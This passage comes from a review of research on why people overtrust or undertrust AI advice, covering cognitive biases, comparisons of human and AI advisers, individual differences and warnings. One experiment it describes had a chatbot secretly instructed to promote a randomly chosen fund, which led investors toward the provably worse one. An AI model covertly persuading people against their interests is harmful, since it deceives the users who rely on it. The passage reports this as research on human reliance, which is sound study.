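| Confirmation bias | Agreement raises acceptance by more than its value as evidence | Agreement raises acceptance; nobody compared the increase with the correct amount |
| Fluency | Rewording an answer changes belief when reliability stays the same | Longer answers and explanations raise belief, though ease of reading may not be the cause |

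Some of these biases lead to conflicting predictions. Suppose a radiologist is sure that a scan is normal and an AI flags a rare tumour. She will take the flag too seriously if she neglects base rates, but dismiss it if confirmation bias dominates. If she is anchored, her response depends on whether she saw the flag before or after she formed her own view. In every case, if the AI explains the flag at length, the fluency of the explanation would make her more likely to accept the flag.

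### One bias or several?

Some researchers favour a single explanation. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that comparisons with anchoring and confirmation bias miss a central feature of overreliance, that people stop seeking or weighing other information. They use base rate neglect as a precise standard for that failure. Rosbach and colleagues also treat the different errors as parts of one tendency, describing anchoring as a facet of automation bias. Rastogi and colleagues' equation gives this position some support, since excessive weight on the AI's output has the same mathematical form whatever its cause.

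Other researchers see overtrust as an outcome that several biases can produce. De Brito Duarte and Campos connect different biases with different features of the user, the task and the AI system, and warn that a design that reduces one bias can trigger another. For instance, showing the AI's answer later may prevent people from anchoring on it, but it gives them time to form a view that the AI then merely confirms. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, note that researchers have documented more than 180 cognitive biases and that human–computer interaction research has no common standard for investigating them. With so many biases to choose from, a researcher can find one that fits almost any result after the fact.

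The evidence favours treating overtrust as an outcome that several biases can produce, because none of the four covers all the main cases. People accept made-up film details even when there is no number to anchor on, no base rate to neglect and no prior view to confirm. They accept longer explanations more readily than short ones, which only fluency or something close to it can explain. In the photograph experiment, people gave the AI's advice too little weight on average but overreacted to it when they had been most certain, and a fixed tendency to overweight AI would not produce both results.

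That does not establish that these four biases cause overtrust. A person can overtrust an AI system without any of them, by overestimating its reliability. That may be all that happened in the film experiments and in the one by Rastogi and colleagues, who overstated the AI's accuracy to participants. Before researchers attribute overtrust to anchoring or fluency, they should ask participants how often they think the AI is right. If those estimates account for how much weight participants give its advice, neither bias is needed to explain the overtrust.

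## Do people trust an AI more than a person who gives the same advice?

Most of the experiments described so far tested only advice from an AI system. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants adopted about 80 per cent of the faulty chatbot answers they looked at, but nobody knows how many they would have adopted from a confident stranger. If people follow human advice of the same quality just as readily, they overtrust advice in general, and psychologists don't need a separate bias towards AI to explain the mistake.

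A fair comparison requires the same advice from both sources, since otherwise people may be responding to better arguments. The sources must also be equally reliable, because people should give more weight to a better adviser. Suppose a person should move 50 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards a human adviser's, and 80 per cent of the way towards a more accurate AI's. Someone who moves 50 per cent for the human and 65 per cent for the AI trusts the AI more, but still gives its advice too little weight.

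### How people respond to other people

People sometimes follow others into obvious errors. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people working alone hardly ever made a mistake. In the first of Stanley Milgram's published experiments on obedience (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to keep using a machine that they believed was giving another person electric shocks, and 26 of them went up to the highest switch.

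Asch's and Milgram's results do not transfer easily to chatbots. Some of Asch's participants later said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. People also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, as chatbot users do. Milgram's participants obeyed less often when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Many of those who obeyed also protested, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they believed.

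A milder form of both effects could carry over to chatbots. People treat agreement among others, or an expert's title, as evidence of truth, which is often reasonable because large groups and experts are often right. They may trust a chatbot in the same way if they see it as an expert or as a summary of what everyone knows.

People usually give ordinary advice too little weight, not too much. Around 2000, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and his colleagues asked people for estimates such as the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. People typically moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, which was too little. Yaniv attributes this "egocentric discounting" to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's.

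People generally discount advice, so overtrust in AI would be an exception. But Yaniv's finding applies to people who have already made an estimate. Someone with no opinion may copy a person's answer as readily as a chatbot's.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers on algorithms and human judgement seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen its errors were less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

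In experiments published in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same numerical advice, for example about the weight of a man in a photograph, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

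Differences in study design explain much of the conflict. The people who avoided the model had seen it make errors and had to rely entirely on one source, while those who favoured the algorithm had not and could adjust their own estimates part of the way towards the algorithm's. Both results would follow if people expect algorithms to be very accurate and trust them much less after seeing errors, or if they rate an algorithm above a stranger but below themselves.

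*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a later meta-analysis, reports that people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it. When they only evaluate the content as bystanders, there is no significant difference. The preference for human advice is also weaker when the decision matters little to the person making it. This may also partly explain why people in the 2019 experiments favoured the algorithm, since a stranger's weight matters little to most people.

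### Investors who preferred human advisers

People who prefer human advisers may still follow an AI's advice. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, tested this in two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants first rated which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for real money over 32 or 26 rounds. In each round they chose an amount to invest, received advice from either an AI or a human adviser, and chose a final amount.

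In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). People moved 43 per cent of the way towards the advice on average, and the researchers found no difference between AI and human advice. The second experiment replicated these results. A later version of the research has three experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). In one of them, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less.

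Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular piece of advice. For example, someone who worries about jobs or privacy can still think an AI's investment tip is sound. This is another case where what people say about AI differs from what they do with its advice.

A score of 56.8 is only a slight preference for humans, since 50 means indifference, which makes the result less paradoxical. People who strongly preferred human advisers did follow human advice more than AI advice, and those who strongly preferred AI did the reverse. On its own, finding no difference among 138 people would be weak evidence that none exists, but three experiments had the same result, so a large difference is unlikely.

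The researchers did not assess whether the advice was good, so the experiments cannot show whether 43 per cent was too much or too little. But they are evidence against a general tendency to favour AI. If people overweighted the AI's advice, they overweighted human advice by about the same amount.

Other investment experiments have found differences in both directions. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,176 people received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional and were more likely to follow ChatGPT's. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) found in four experiments with 3,600 Americans that people responded less to a stock analyst's forecast when the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. These participants were judging a person who used AI, not an AI alone, and may have thought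 less of an analyst who needed its help.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with bank customers, also found that human involvement made AI advice more appealing. The researchers attribute most of this effect to a peripheral cue, a feature that makes advice more attractive without improving it. Customers can therefore overvalue the human part of a service too.

### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

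Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave investors a choice in which one option was provably better. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They decided how much to put into an index fund every period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent.

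Which fund is better depends only on the size of the contribution. Ignoring growth, a contribution of 100 units leaves 98 × 0.91, or about 89.2, in Fund A and 94 × 0.97, or about 91.2, in Fund B. A contribution of 50 leaves about 43.7 in Fund A and 42.7 in Fund B. The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so Fund A is better for contributions up to 66 and Fund B for larger ones, whatever the market does, and a taste for risk can't justify choosing the worse fund.

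Of the 300 investors who had no adviser, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The others, about 600 for each type of adviser, had to exchange messages with one before choosing:

- **A neutral chatbot** used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random, and did not tell investors about this instruction. When they asked the same model for the better fund without such an instruction, it was right 99 per cent of the time.
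- **A bank chatbot** worked the same way, but investors learned that it belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice.
- **A human adviser** was another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the adviser had to promote. Investors knew that the adviser could earn a bonus, but not which fund would trigger it.

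When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 34.4 per cent of investors chose the better one, a fall of 29.3 percentage points. When human advisers promoted the worse fund, 48.8 per cent chose the better one, a fall of about 15 points. The chatbots also helped investors more than human advisers did when promoting the better fund. Greubel and colleagues had expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but investors followed it about as often as the neutral one.

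The results also allow a rough signal detection analysis. For investors without an adviser, the table counts one randomly chosen fund as the promoted one, although nobody promoted it to them.

| Adviser | Chose promoted fund when it was better | Chose promoted fund when it was worse | Discrimination (*d'*) | Acceptance threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% | 0.73 | −0.77 |
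| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| Human adviser | 80.1% | 51.2% | 0.81 | −0.44 |

The chatbots changed how readily investors accepted a recommendation, but investors in every group could tell the better fund from the worse one about equally well. With good and bad recommendations equally common, between 61 and 65 per cent of investors chose the better fund whichever adviser they had, and about the same share did so with no adviser.

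This does not establish that people trust AI more than humans, because the chatbots and the human advisers wrote their own messages. Both used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations at similar rates, but the chatbots' messages were longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the higher ratings for AI advice accounted for a considerable share of the gap. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' messages, so it may have favoured its own style. Still, a difference in persuasiveness would fit earlier findings that language models write more persuasive arguments than paid humans.

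The human advisers were also mostly amateurs. In an exploratory comparison with 200 investors, advisers who said they worked in finance narrowed but did not close the gap. Researchers could have human advisers send the chatbot's messages as their own to separate trust in the source from the quality of the argument.

Participants had little money at stake. If the index grew at its average rate, someone who invested everything lost about six pence by choosing the worse fund, and the expected loss was at most about nine pence for any contribution. Participants earned around 32 pence a minute, so they could earn six pence in about ten seconds. By the payoff standard, following a plausible recommendation was a defensible shortcut, whether it came from a chatbot or a human. The small stakes cannot explain why the chatbots had more influence than the humans, but people might resist both more when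 choosing a real pension.

### The same advice with a different label

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI advice that differed only in its supposed source. The 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were photographs of real people or computer-made images. Some read predictions supposedly made by 100 people with expertise in facial recognition, and others read predictions supposedly made by an algorithm trained for the task. Both kinds of guidance were right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, but participants did not know this.

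Participants agreed with the supposed AI on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the supposed experts on 46.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored the guidance would have agreed with it on about 40 faces. The results are consistent with people copying the AI on about one face in five and the experts on about one in six, and using their own judgement on the rest.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with correct guidance on about 13 more faces than with incorrect guidance. But people who never read the guidance would also agree with it more often when it was correct, since they would judge many faces correctly on their own. In an earlier study without guidance, people judged these faces correctly about 71 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, ignoring the guidance would have produced a difference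 of about 17 faces. The observed difference of 13 implies an accuracy of about 66 per cent, so the guidance probably made people slightly less accurate. Luck may explain part of the drop, because the researchers selected faces that people in the earlier study had judged relatively well, and some of those people may have guessed correctly.

The researchers also found that people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only when they had AI guidance. Trust in humans made no such difference among those who had human guidance. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* presents this as a sign that AI may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. But the AI questionnaire asked what people thought of the technology, while the human one asked whether most people are honest and trustworthy. A person can think that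 most people are honest without thinking that they are good at spotting fake faces. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have asked participants how accurate they expected the experts and the algorithm to be.

The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026), students tried to detect AI-generated fake news with advice from ChatGPT, fellow students or linguistic experts. They relied on ChatGPT more than on fellow students. This may be sensible, since a student has no obvious reason to think that another student is good at the task. If a chatbot influences people more than an amateur does but no more than 100 experts do, people may simply be weighing its advice by how capable they think it is.

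### Why an AI can seem surer than a person

People might also give an AI's advice more weight than the same advice from a person because they think the AI is more confident of it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with about 500 people in total. Participants watched human and AI agents make simple visual choices and rated how confident each seemed. They rated the AI as more confident even when it behaved exactly as the human did.

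The effect also appeared with general knowledge questions, but it was smaller when the agents categorised emotions, a more subjective task. When Colombatto and Fleming changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities, the confidence ratings changed too. Participants therefore seem to have based their ratings on an assumption that the AI was good at the task, and to have expected less of it when the task called for human understanding.

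Colombatto and Fleming call this an illusion of confidence. Participants rated how sure an agent seemed, not how likely it was to be right, so the result does not show overtrust. But it suggests how overtrust could start. When a human adviser hesitates, a listener has reason to doubt the answer, but people who expect a machine to be accurate may not doubt its answer when it hesitates.

People may expect a machine to outperform a human even after being told that it does not. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people were less confident in their own answers when they thought their partner was a machine, although the researchers had told them it performed as well as a human. The researchers speculate that participants assumed the machine was better anyway. If so, this is closer to a bias about AI than anything in the investment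 experiments, because participants had been told how reliable the machine was. However, people can lose confidence in themselves without gaining confidence in the machine, and the researchers say the cause is unclear.

### Too little weight and too little effort

When people have evidence of their own, they can also give AI too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky rewarded people for correctly judging statements as true or false. Some participants saw GPT-4o's well-calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

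When the AI's estimate was close to 0 or 100 per cent, people who saw it made more mistakes than they would have made by following it every time. This underreliance may have occurred because people undervalued the AI's estimates or because they overvalued their own knowledge. To tell these causes apart, the researchers compared judgements made with and without the AI's estimates and calculated how strongly people responded to each source of information. People gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave their own information too much.

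That differs from the team's research on radiologists, which attributed the underuse of AI mainly to a low opinion of it. Both explanations fit Yaniv's finding that people discount advice, but they call for different remedies. Praising the AI would not help someone who already has a fair opinion of it. The researchers also estimate that mistakes in combining the two sources caused at least 7.7 per cent of wrong judgements. Other errors arose because neither the person nor the AI had enough information.

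The same participants made less effort when the AI was confident. This resembles automation bias, yet they were underusing the AI. People can both make less effort and underuse the AI because the two happen at different points in a decision. A person who sees a confident estimate may do less research, then give too much weight to their own findings.

Suppose an AI estimates that a statement is 95 per cent likely to be true, which is odds of 19 to 1. A person then makes a quick check that suggests it is false. Such checks are right 75 per cent of the time, so the result counts 3 to 1 against the statement. If the two sources are independent, the correct odds are 19 to 3, or about an 86 per cent chance that the statement is true. But if the person thinks the checks are right 96 per cent of the time, they will count the result as 24 to 1 against. The odds become 19 to 24, so the person answers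 "false" and wrongly overrules the AI, even though they gave its estimate the right weight.

If the AI's confidence also made the person hurry, the check might be right only 70 per cent of the time. It would then deserve even less weight, so giving it the same weight as before would be a larger mistake. In the fact-checking experiment, reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate. Making less effort can also be sensible by the payoff standard.

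Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people tended to accept wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence and to reject correct advice when it expressed low confidence. An average rate of reliance would hide both errors, since the extra acceptances and rejections could cancel out.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain cases barely improved accuracy. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. On tasks like this one, giving the AI too little weight becomes a more serious mistake as models improve.

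This result conflicts with the evidence of overtrust partly because some people already had an opinion and others did not. The fact-checkers, like the dermatologists who kept their own diagnoses, had some knowledge of the question and trusted it too much over the AI's answer. Most people who were asked about obscure film details had no such knowledge to overrate, so they had less reason to reject a wrong answer. This does not explain the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, in which the people who were surest of a stranger's age changed their estimates most when the AI disagreed.

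## Are some people consistently more prone to overtrust?

People in the same experiment often treat the same AI differently. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, while the rest opened it at least twice. Such differences could reflect a lasting trait, in which case someone who overtrusts a chatbot on a logic puzzle today would also overtrust it on a tax question next month. They could also reflect chance, mood or what each person knew.

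A group average cannot show whether some people are consistently more prone to overtrust. Suppose a group accepts 80 per cent of an AI system's wrong answers. Each person might have an 80 per cent chance of accepting each wrong answer, or four people in five might accept all of them and the rest none. It makes sense to look for the people most at risk only if the group is divided as in the second case.

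To find out, researchers need a measure with good test consistency, meaning that it gives the same person similar scores across items or occasions. Internal consistency shows whether people who score high on some items of a test also score high on the others. If a test has *k* items and the average correlation between two of them is *r*, then

internal consistency = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Internal consistency is zero when a questionnaire's items have nothing in common and one when they all rank people identically. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70. A retest correlation compares the same people's scores on two occasions, and it is high when people keep roughly the same rank. A questionnaire about today's mood could have excellent internal consistency and a poor retest correlation, because moods change.

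### How consistent are the established biases?

Most research on cognitive biases compares groups. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, warns that this can falsely suggest that everyone is equally susceptible. Early attempts to score individuals gave poor results. Toplak and colleagues (2011) averaged people's performance on 15 classic tasks and found an internal consistency of 0.484. By the formula above, the average correlation between tasks was only about 0.06, so a person's result on one task barely predicted their result on another.

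Aczel and colleagues had similar trouble when they tested two versions of a 13-task survey on 1,279 people. They had rewritten the tasks to make the versions comparable, but internal consistency was only 0.37 for one and 0.23 for the other. Different biases also went together in each version. A task's cover story and wording may therefore affect who seems biased.

These figures are low partly because the researchers used a single item for each bias, which makes each score noisy. Berthet describes better results from tests with several items per bias. Teovanović and colleagues measured seven biases this way, including anchoring and base rate neglect, and the scores for all but one had an internal consistency above 0.70. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found values between 0.54 and 0.77 for seven decision-making tasks, with retest correlations of around 0.50. But correlations between different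 biases remained low, so someone can be consistently prone to anchoring without being prone to bias in general.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023), a later review by Berthet and de Gardelle, covers 41 biases and 108 studies with nearly 59,000 participants. Of the 78 studies that used several items per task, only 14 reported internal consistency, and only two of all 108 studies reported retest correlations. The internal consistencies were mostly above 0.70, though researchers may have been less likely to publish low ones. Internal consistency was repeatedly low for the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) and for framing effects (choosing differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses). Both still count as biases, so overtrust could be a bias without being a stable trait.

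The inventory also describes a trade-off between showing that a bias exists and finding out who has it. If nearly everyone falls for a trick question, the average effect is large, but the question cannot show who is more prone to the bias. The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used have this problem, because almost everyone with access to the AI gave an answer.

### Who followed the faulty chatbot?

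After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants filled in short questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. For each trait, the table shows the odds that a person one standard deviation above average followed the chatbot, divided by the odds for an average person. A value above one means that people with more of the trait followed the chatbot more.

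| Trait | First experiment: following faulty answers | Second experiment: following any answer | All studies: adopting a faulty answer instead of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Need for cognition | 0.7 (within chance) | 0.8 (within chance) | 0.5 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.2 | 1.1 (within chance) | 0.4 |

The pattern for trust was consistent across the studies, but the patterns for fluid intelligence and need for cognition were not. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, nevertheless describes the patterns as consistent. Fluid intelligence made a large difference in the first experiment and no detectable difference in the second, while need for cognition mattered only in the combined analysis. In the first experiment, people with a greater need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but once they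 had opened it, they were not detectably better at resisting its mistakes.

The experiments also provide little information about any one person. In the first experiment, how often each person followed faulty answers was measured from about two decisions. With hundreds of participants, that is enough to detect an association between trust and following faulty answers, but not to identify who is prone to overtrust.

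The results also don't show that trust in AI is a lasting trait. Participants rated their trust minutes after using the chatbot, and those who had just copied several answers may have reported more trust as a result. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI. It hypothesizes that reliance depends on momentary trust, which can change from one decision to the next. If so, a high score might reflect the participant's last few minutes with the chatbot more than a stable tendency to trust AI.

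### People who always check and people who never do

The clearest sign of consistent differences between people comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The researchers asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

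Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. If everyone had had the same 50 per cent chance of checking each answer, we would expect only about six people to check all or none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking.

People were less consistent in whether they accepted wrong answers than in whether they checked. As a rough comparison, differences between people accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in checking that remained after Yazan and colleagues' statistical models adjusted for trust and the other measured factors. For agreement with wrong answers, the share was about 35 per cent, and the rest came from differences between questions and from chance.

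Even the strong result for checking comes from a single session. A participant may decide at the start to do a survey carefully or quickly, and do so for all 20 minutes. The same person might behave differently when choosing a medicine. People who visited more ordinary websites were also not detectably more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

Trust had a similar effect on agreement with right and wrong answers. Compared with participants of average trust, those one standard deviation above average had about 1.7 times the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was right and twice the odds when it was wrong. They seem to have accepted answers more readily, rather than being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accepting answers more readily would usually help with a more accurate chatbot.

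### Does knowing about AI protect people?

In the same experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots and AI were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not detectably less likely to agree with its wrong answers. Each question had four options, so a person could reject the chatbot's answer and still choose another wrong one. These people may have been no better at knowing when to reject the chatbot's answer, but better at finding the right one after they rejected it.

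Participants who felt familiar with the topic of a question agreed with wrong answers more often. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that expertise helps, because people can feel familiar with a topic without knowing much about it. Participants also rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, which could have made the topic feel familiar.

Self-ratings of AI knowledge have a similar weakness. *Beyond AI Literacy* combines three studies, with 2,765 people in total, that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, and the margin of error included zero. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but it gives no reason to treat a confident self-rating as evidence of knowledge.

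Tests of knowledge look more promising. The review describes a 20-question test of generative AI literacy that predicted students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did. In a study of 800 adults in Israel, those who knew more about evaluating AI-generated information trusted generative AI less. But lower trust is not necessarily better judged, and neither result shows how many wrong answers these people would accept.

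### What the new questionnaires predict

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the best tested of several recent questionnaires about how people use AI. The questionnaire's 13 items cover whether people verify AI outputs, want to understand how AI works and reflect on the wider effects of relying on it. Scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with a measure of people's tendency to present themselves favourably, which suggests that high scores did not just reflect that tendency.

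Lau and colleagues also compared the questionnaire scores with behaviour. In their last study, 191 people used a chatbot interface to judge 12 statements, half of them false. Some statements came with a useful link, others with a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. Participants marked each statement correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Questionnaire scores explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25.

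Accuracy on this task combines accepting true statements with rejecting false ones, so high scorers were not necessarily better at resisting wrong answers. The researchers also counted "unsure" as a mistake, which rewarded people willing to commit to an answer. High scorers had their clearest advantage when the chatbot provided no useful link. Lau and colleagues suggest that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but these participants may also have already known more of the answers.

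Other questionnaires are less closely related to overtrust. *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem solving*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a scale that students fill in after working with AI. According to *Beyond AI Literacy*, the scale distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The researchers found the same four types of behaviour in a maze activity and a policy-drafting activity. This suggests that the scale suits different tasks, but it doesn't show that students who used AI thoughtlessly on one task would do so on the other.

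The Generative AI Dependency Scale measures preoccupation with AI, its negative consequences and withdrawal when it is unavailable. Higher scores were associated with lower task performance and less critical thinking. A person could depend heavily on AI in this sense and still judge its accuracy correctly. Lau and colleagues even found that people who reported more critical thinking about AI also reported slightly more dependency on it (correlation 0.19).

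| Measure | Type | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bias tasks combined (Toplak and colleagues) | Behaviour | 0.48 | — |
| 13 bias tasks combined, two versions (Aczel and colleagues) | Behaviour | 0.37 and 0.23 | — |
| Seven decision-making tasks, scored separately (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues) | Behaviour | 0.54 to 0.77 | About 0.50 |
| Critical thinking in AI use (Lau and colleagues) | Questionnaire | 0.92 | 0.70 after one week, 0.65 after two |
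| Generative AI Dependency Scale | Questionnaire | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.87 |

The questionnaires are more consistent than the behavioural tests, partly because they ask people several similar questions about themselves. A questionnaire can be consistent without identifying people prone to overtrust. To show that it does identify them, researchers would need evidence that its scores predict how far people overestimate an AI's accuracy.

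### Knowledge can look like resistance to bias

People who know a subject reject more wrong answers, whatever they think of AI. Suppose Anna knows the answers to 60 per cent of a set of questions and Ben knows 20 per cent. Both accept the AI's answer only when they don't know the answer themselves. If the AI gets every question wrong, Anna accepts 40 per cent of its answers and Ben accepts 80 per cent. Ben seems twice as gullible as Anna, although both follow the same rule.

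The comparison can even rank people in the wrong order. Suppose Carla knows as much as Anna but defers to the AI on half of the questions she knows the answer to. She accepts 70 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, which is fewer than Ben accepts, but she abandons correct answers of her own and Ben never does.

Shaw and Nave's results for intelligence are open to this objection. Their puzzles test reasoning, so people who reason well can more easily see that a faulty answer is wrong. The combined analysis makes the problem worse because it compares people who adopted a faulty answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, and good reasoners were bound to do better by that measure. The researchers could not remove the effect of ability because people with a chatbot answered at most one question without it. The result for trust is harder to attribute to reasoning ability, since trust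 had little correlation with the other traits.

Expertise raises the same difficulty. When very experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do, they may be judging the AI more accurately, or they may just see that the suggestion is wrong. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Under that definition, researchers are partly measuring knowledge of the subject. Such a measure is useful for deciding who should supervise an AI system in a hospital, but not for identifying who is biased.

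### A test that would separate bias from knowledge

To separate the two, researchers could test the same people on several subjects in three sessions, weeks apart. In the first session, participants would answer questions on medicine, law and history without help. The researchers would use the results to choose new questions that each person should get right about half the time. A doctor would get harder medical questions than a lawyer, so differences in knowledge would no longer explain why one of them accepted more wrong answers.

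In the second session, participants would see an AI system's answers and estimate how likely each one was to be correct. The AI would be right 60 per cent of the time in one subject, 80 per cent in another and 95 per cent in the third, with the pairing chosen at random for each person. Practice questions with feedback would give everyone a chance to learn these rates. Two participants might then give the following average estimates:

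| AI's reliability | Dana's estimate | Dana's overtrust | Eli's estimate | Eli's overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 25 points | 75% | 15 points |
| 80% | 85% | 5 points | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 85% | −10 points | 98% | 3 points |

Suppose Dana has the same opinion of every AI system, which is too high for one that is right 60 per cent of the time and too low for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Eli responds to the evidence but always overestimates a system's accuracy. An experimenter who tested only the 60 per cent system would conclude that Dana was more prone to overtrust, while one who tested only the 95 per cent system would conclude that Eli was.

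The third session would repeat the test with new questions and a new pairing of subjects and error rates. If the same people overestimated the AI most in every subject, and did so again weeks later, overtrust would be a stable trait. If their scores were consistent only within a subject, they would have separate habits for subjects such as medicine and law.

Such a test would need many questions. Suppose people's true rates of accepting wrong AI answers average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A score based on two wrong answers per person, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, would have a test consistency of about 0.17. Reaching 0.70 would take about 24 wrong answers. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time makes that many mistakes in 120 questions, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time makes them in 480. Fewer questions are needed if the test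 asks for probability estimates, because correct answers then also provide information about overtrust.

Trust questionnaires would need a separate session. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Questioning trust in AI research* that answering questions about a behaviour can change it, so the questionnaires might affect how much people then rely on the AI. The researchers could also tell participants that some of the answers came from a human adviser with the same record of accuracy. If the same people overestimated both advisers, their trait would be a readiness to believe advice in general rather than advice from AI in particular.

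## Do remedies for other biases work on overtrust?

Testing remedies can help identify what causes overtrust, because each remedy assumes a different cause. A warning should help people who think the AI is rarely wrong. Answering before seeing the advice should help people who anchor on it, and links to sources should help people who find checking too much work. A remedy's success is only indirect evidence for the cause it assumes, since a remedy can work without removing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache.

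Researchers have to test each remedy on correct advice as well as wrong advice. If a remedy makes people accept less of both, it has probably just made them more reluctant to accept advice, without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong. That helps only if they were accepting too much before.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

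In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The later experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same type of sample after the AI was gone |
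|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
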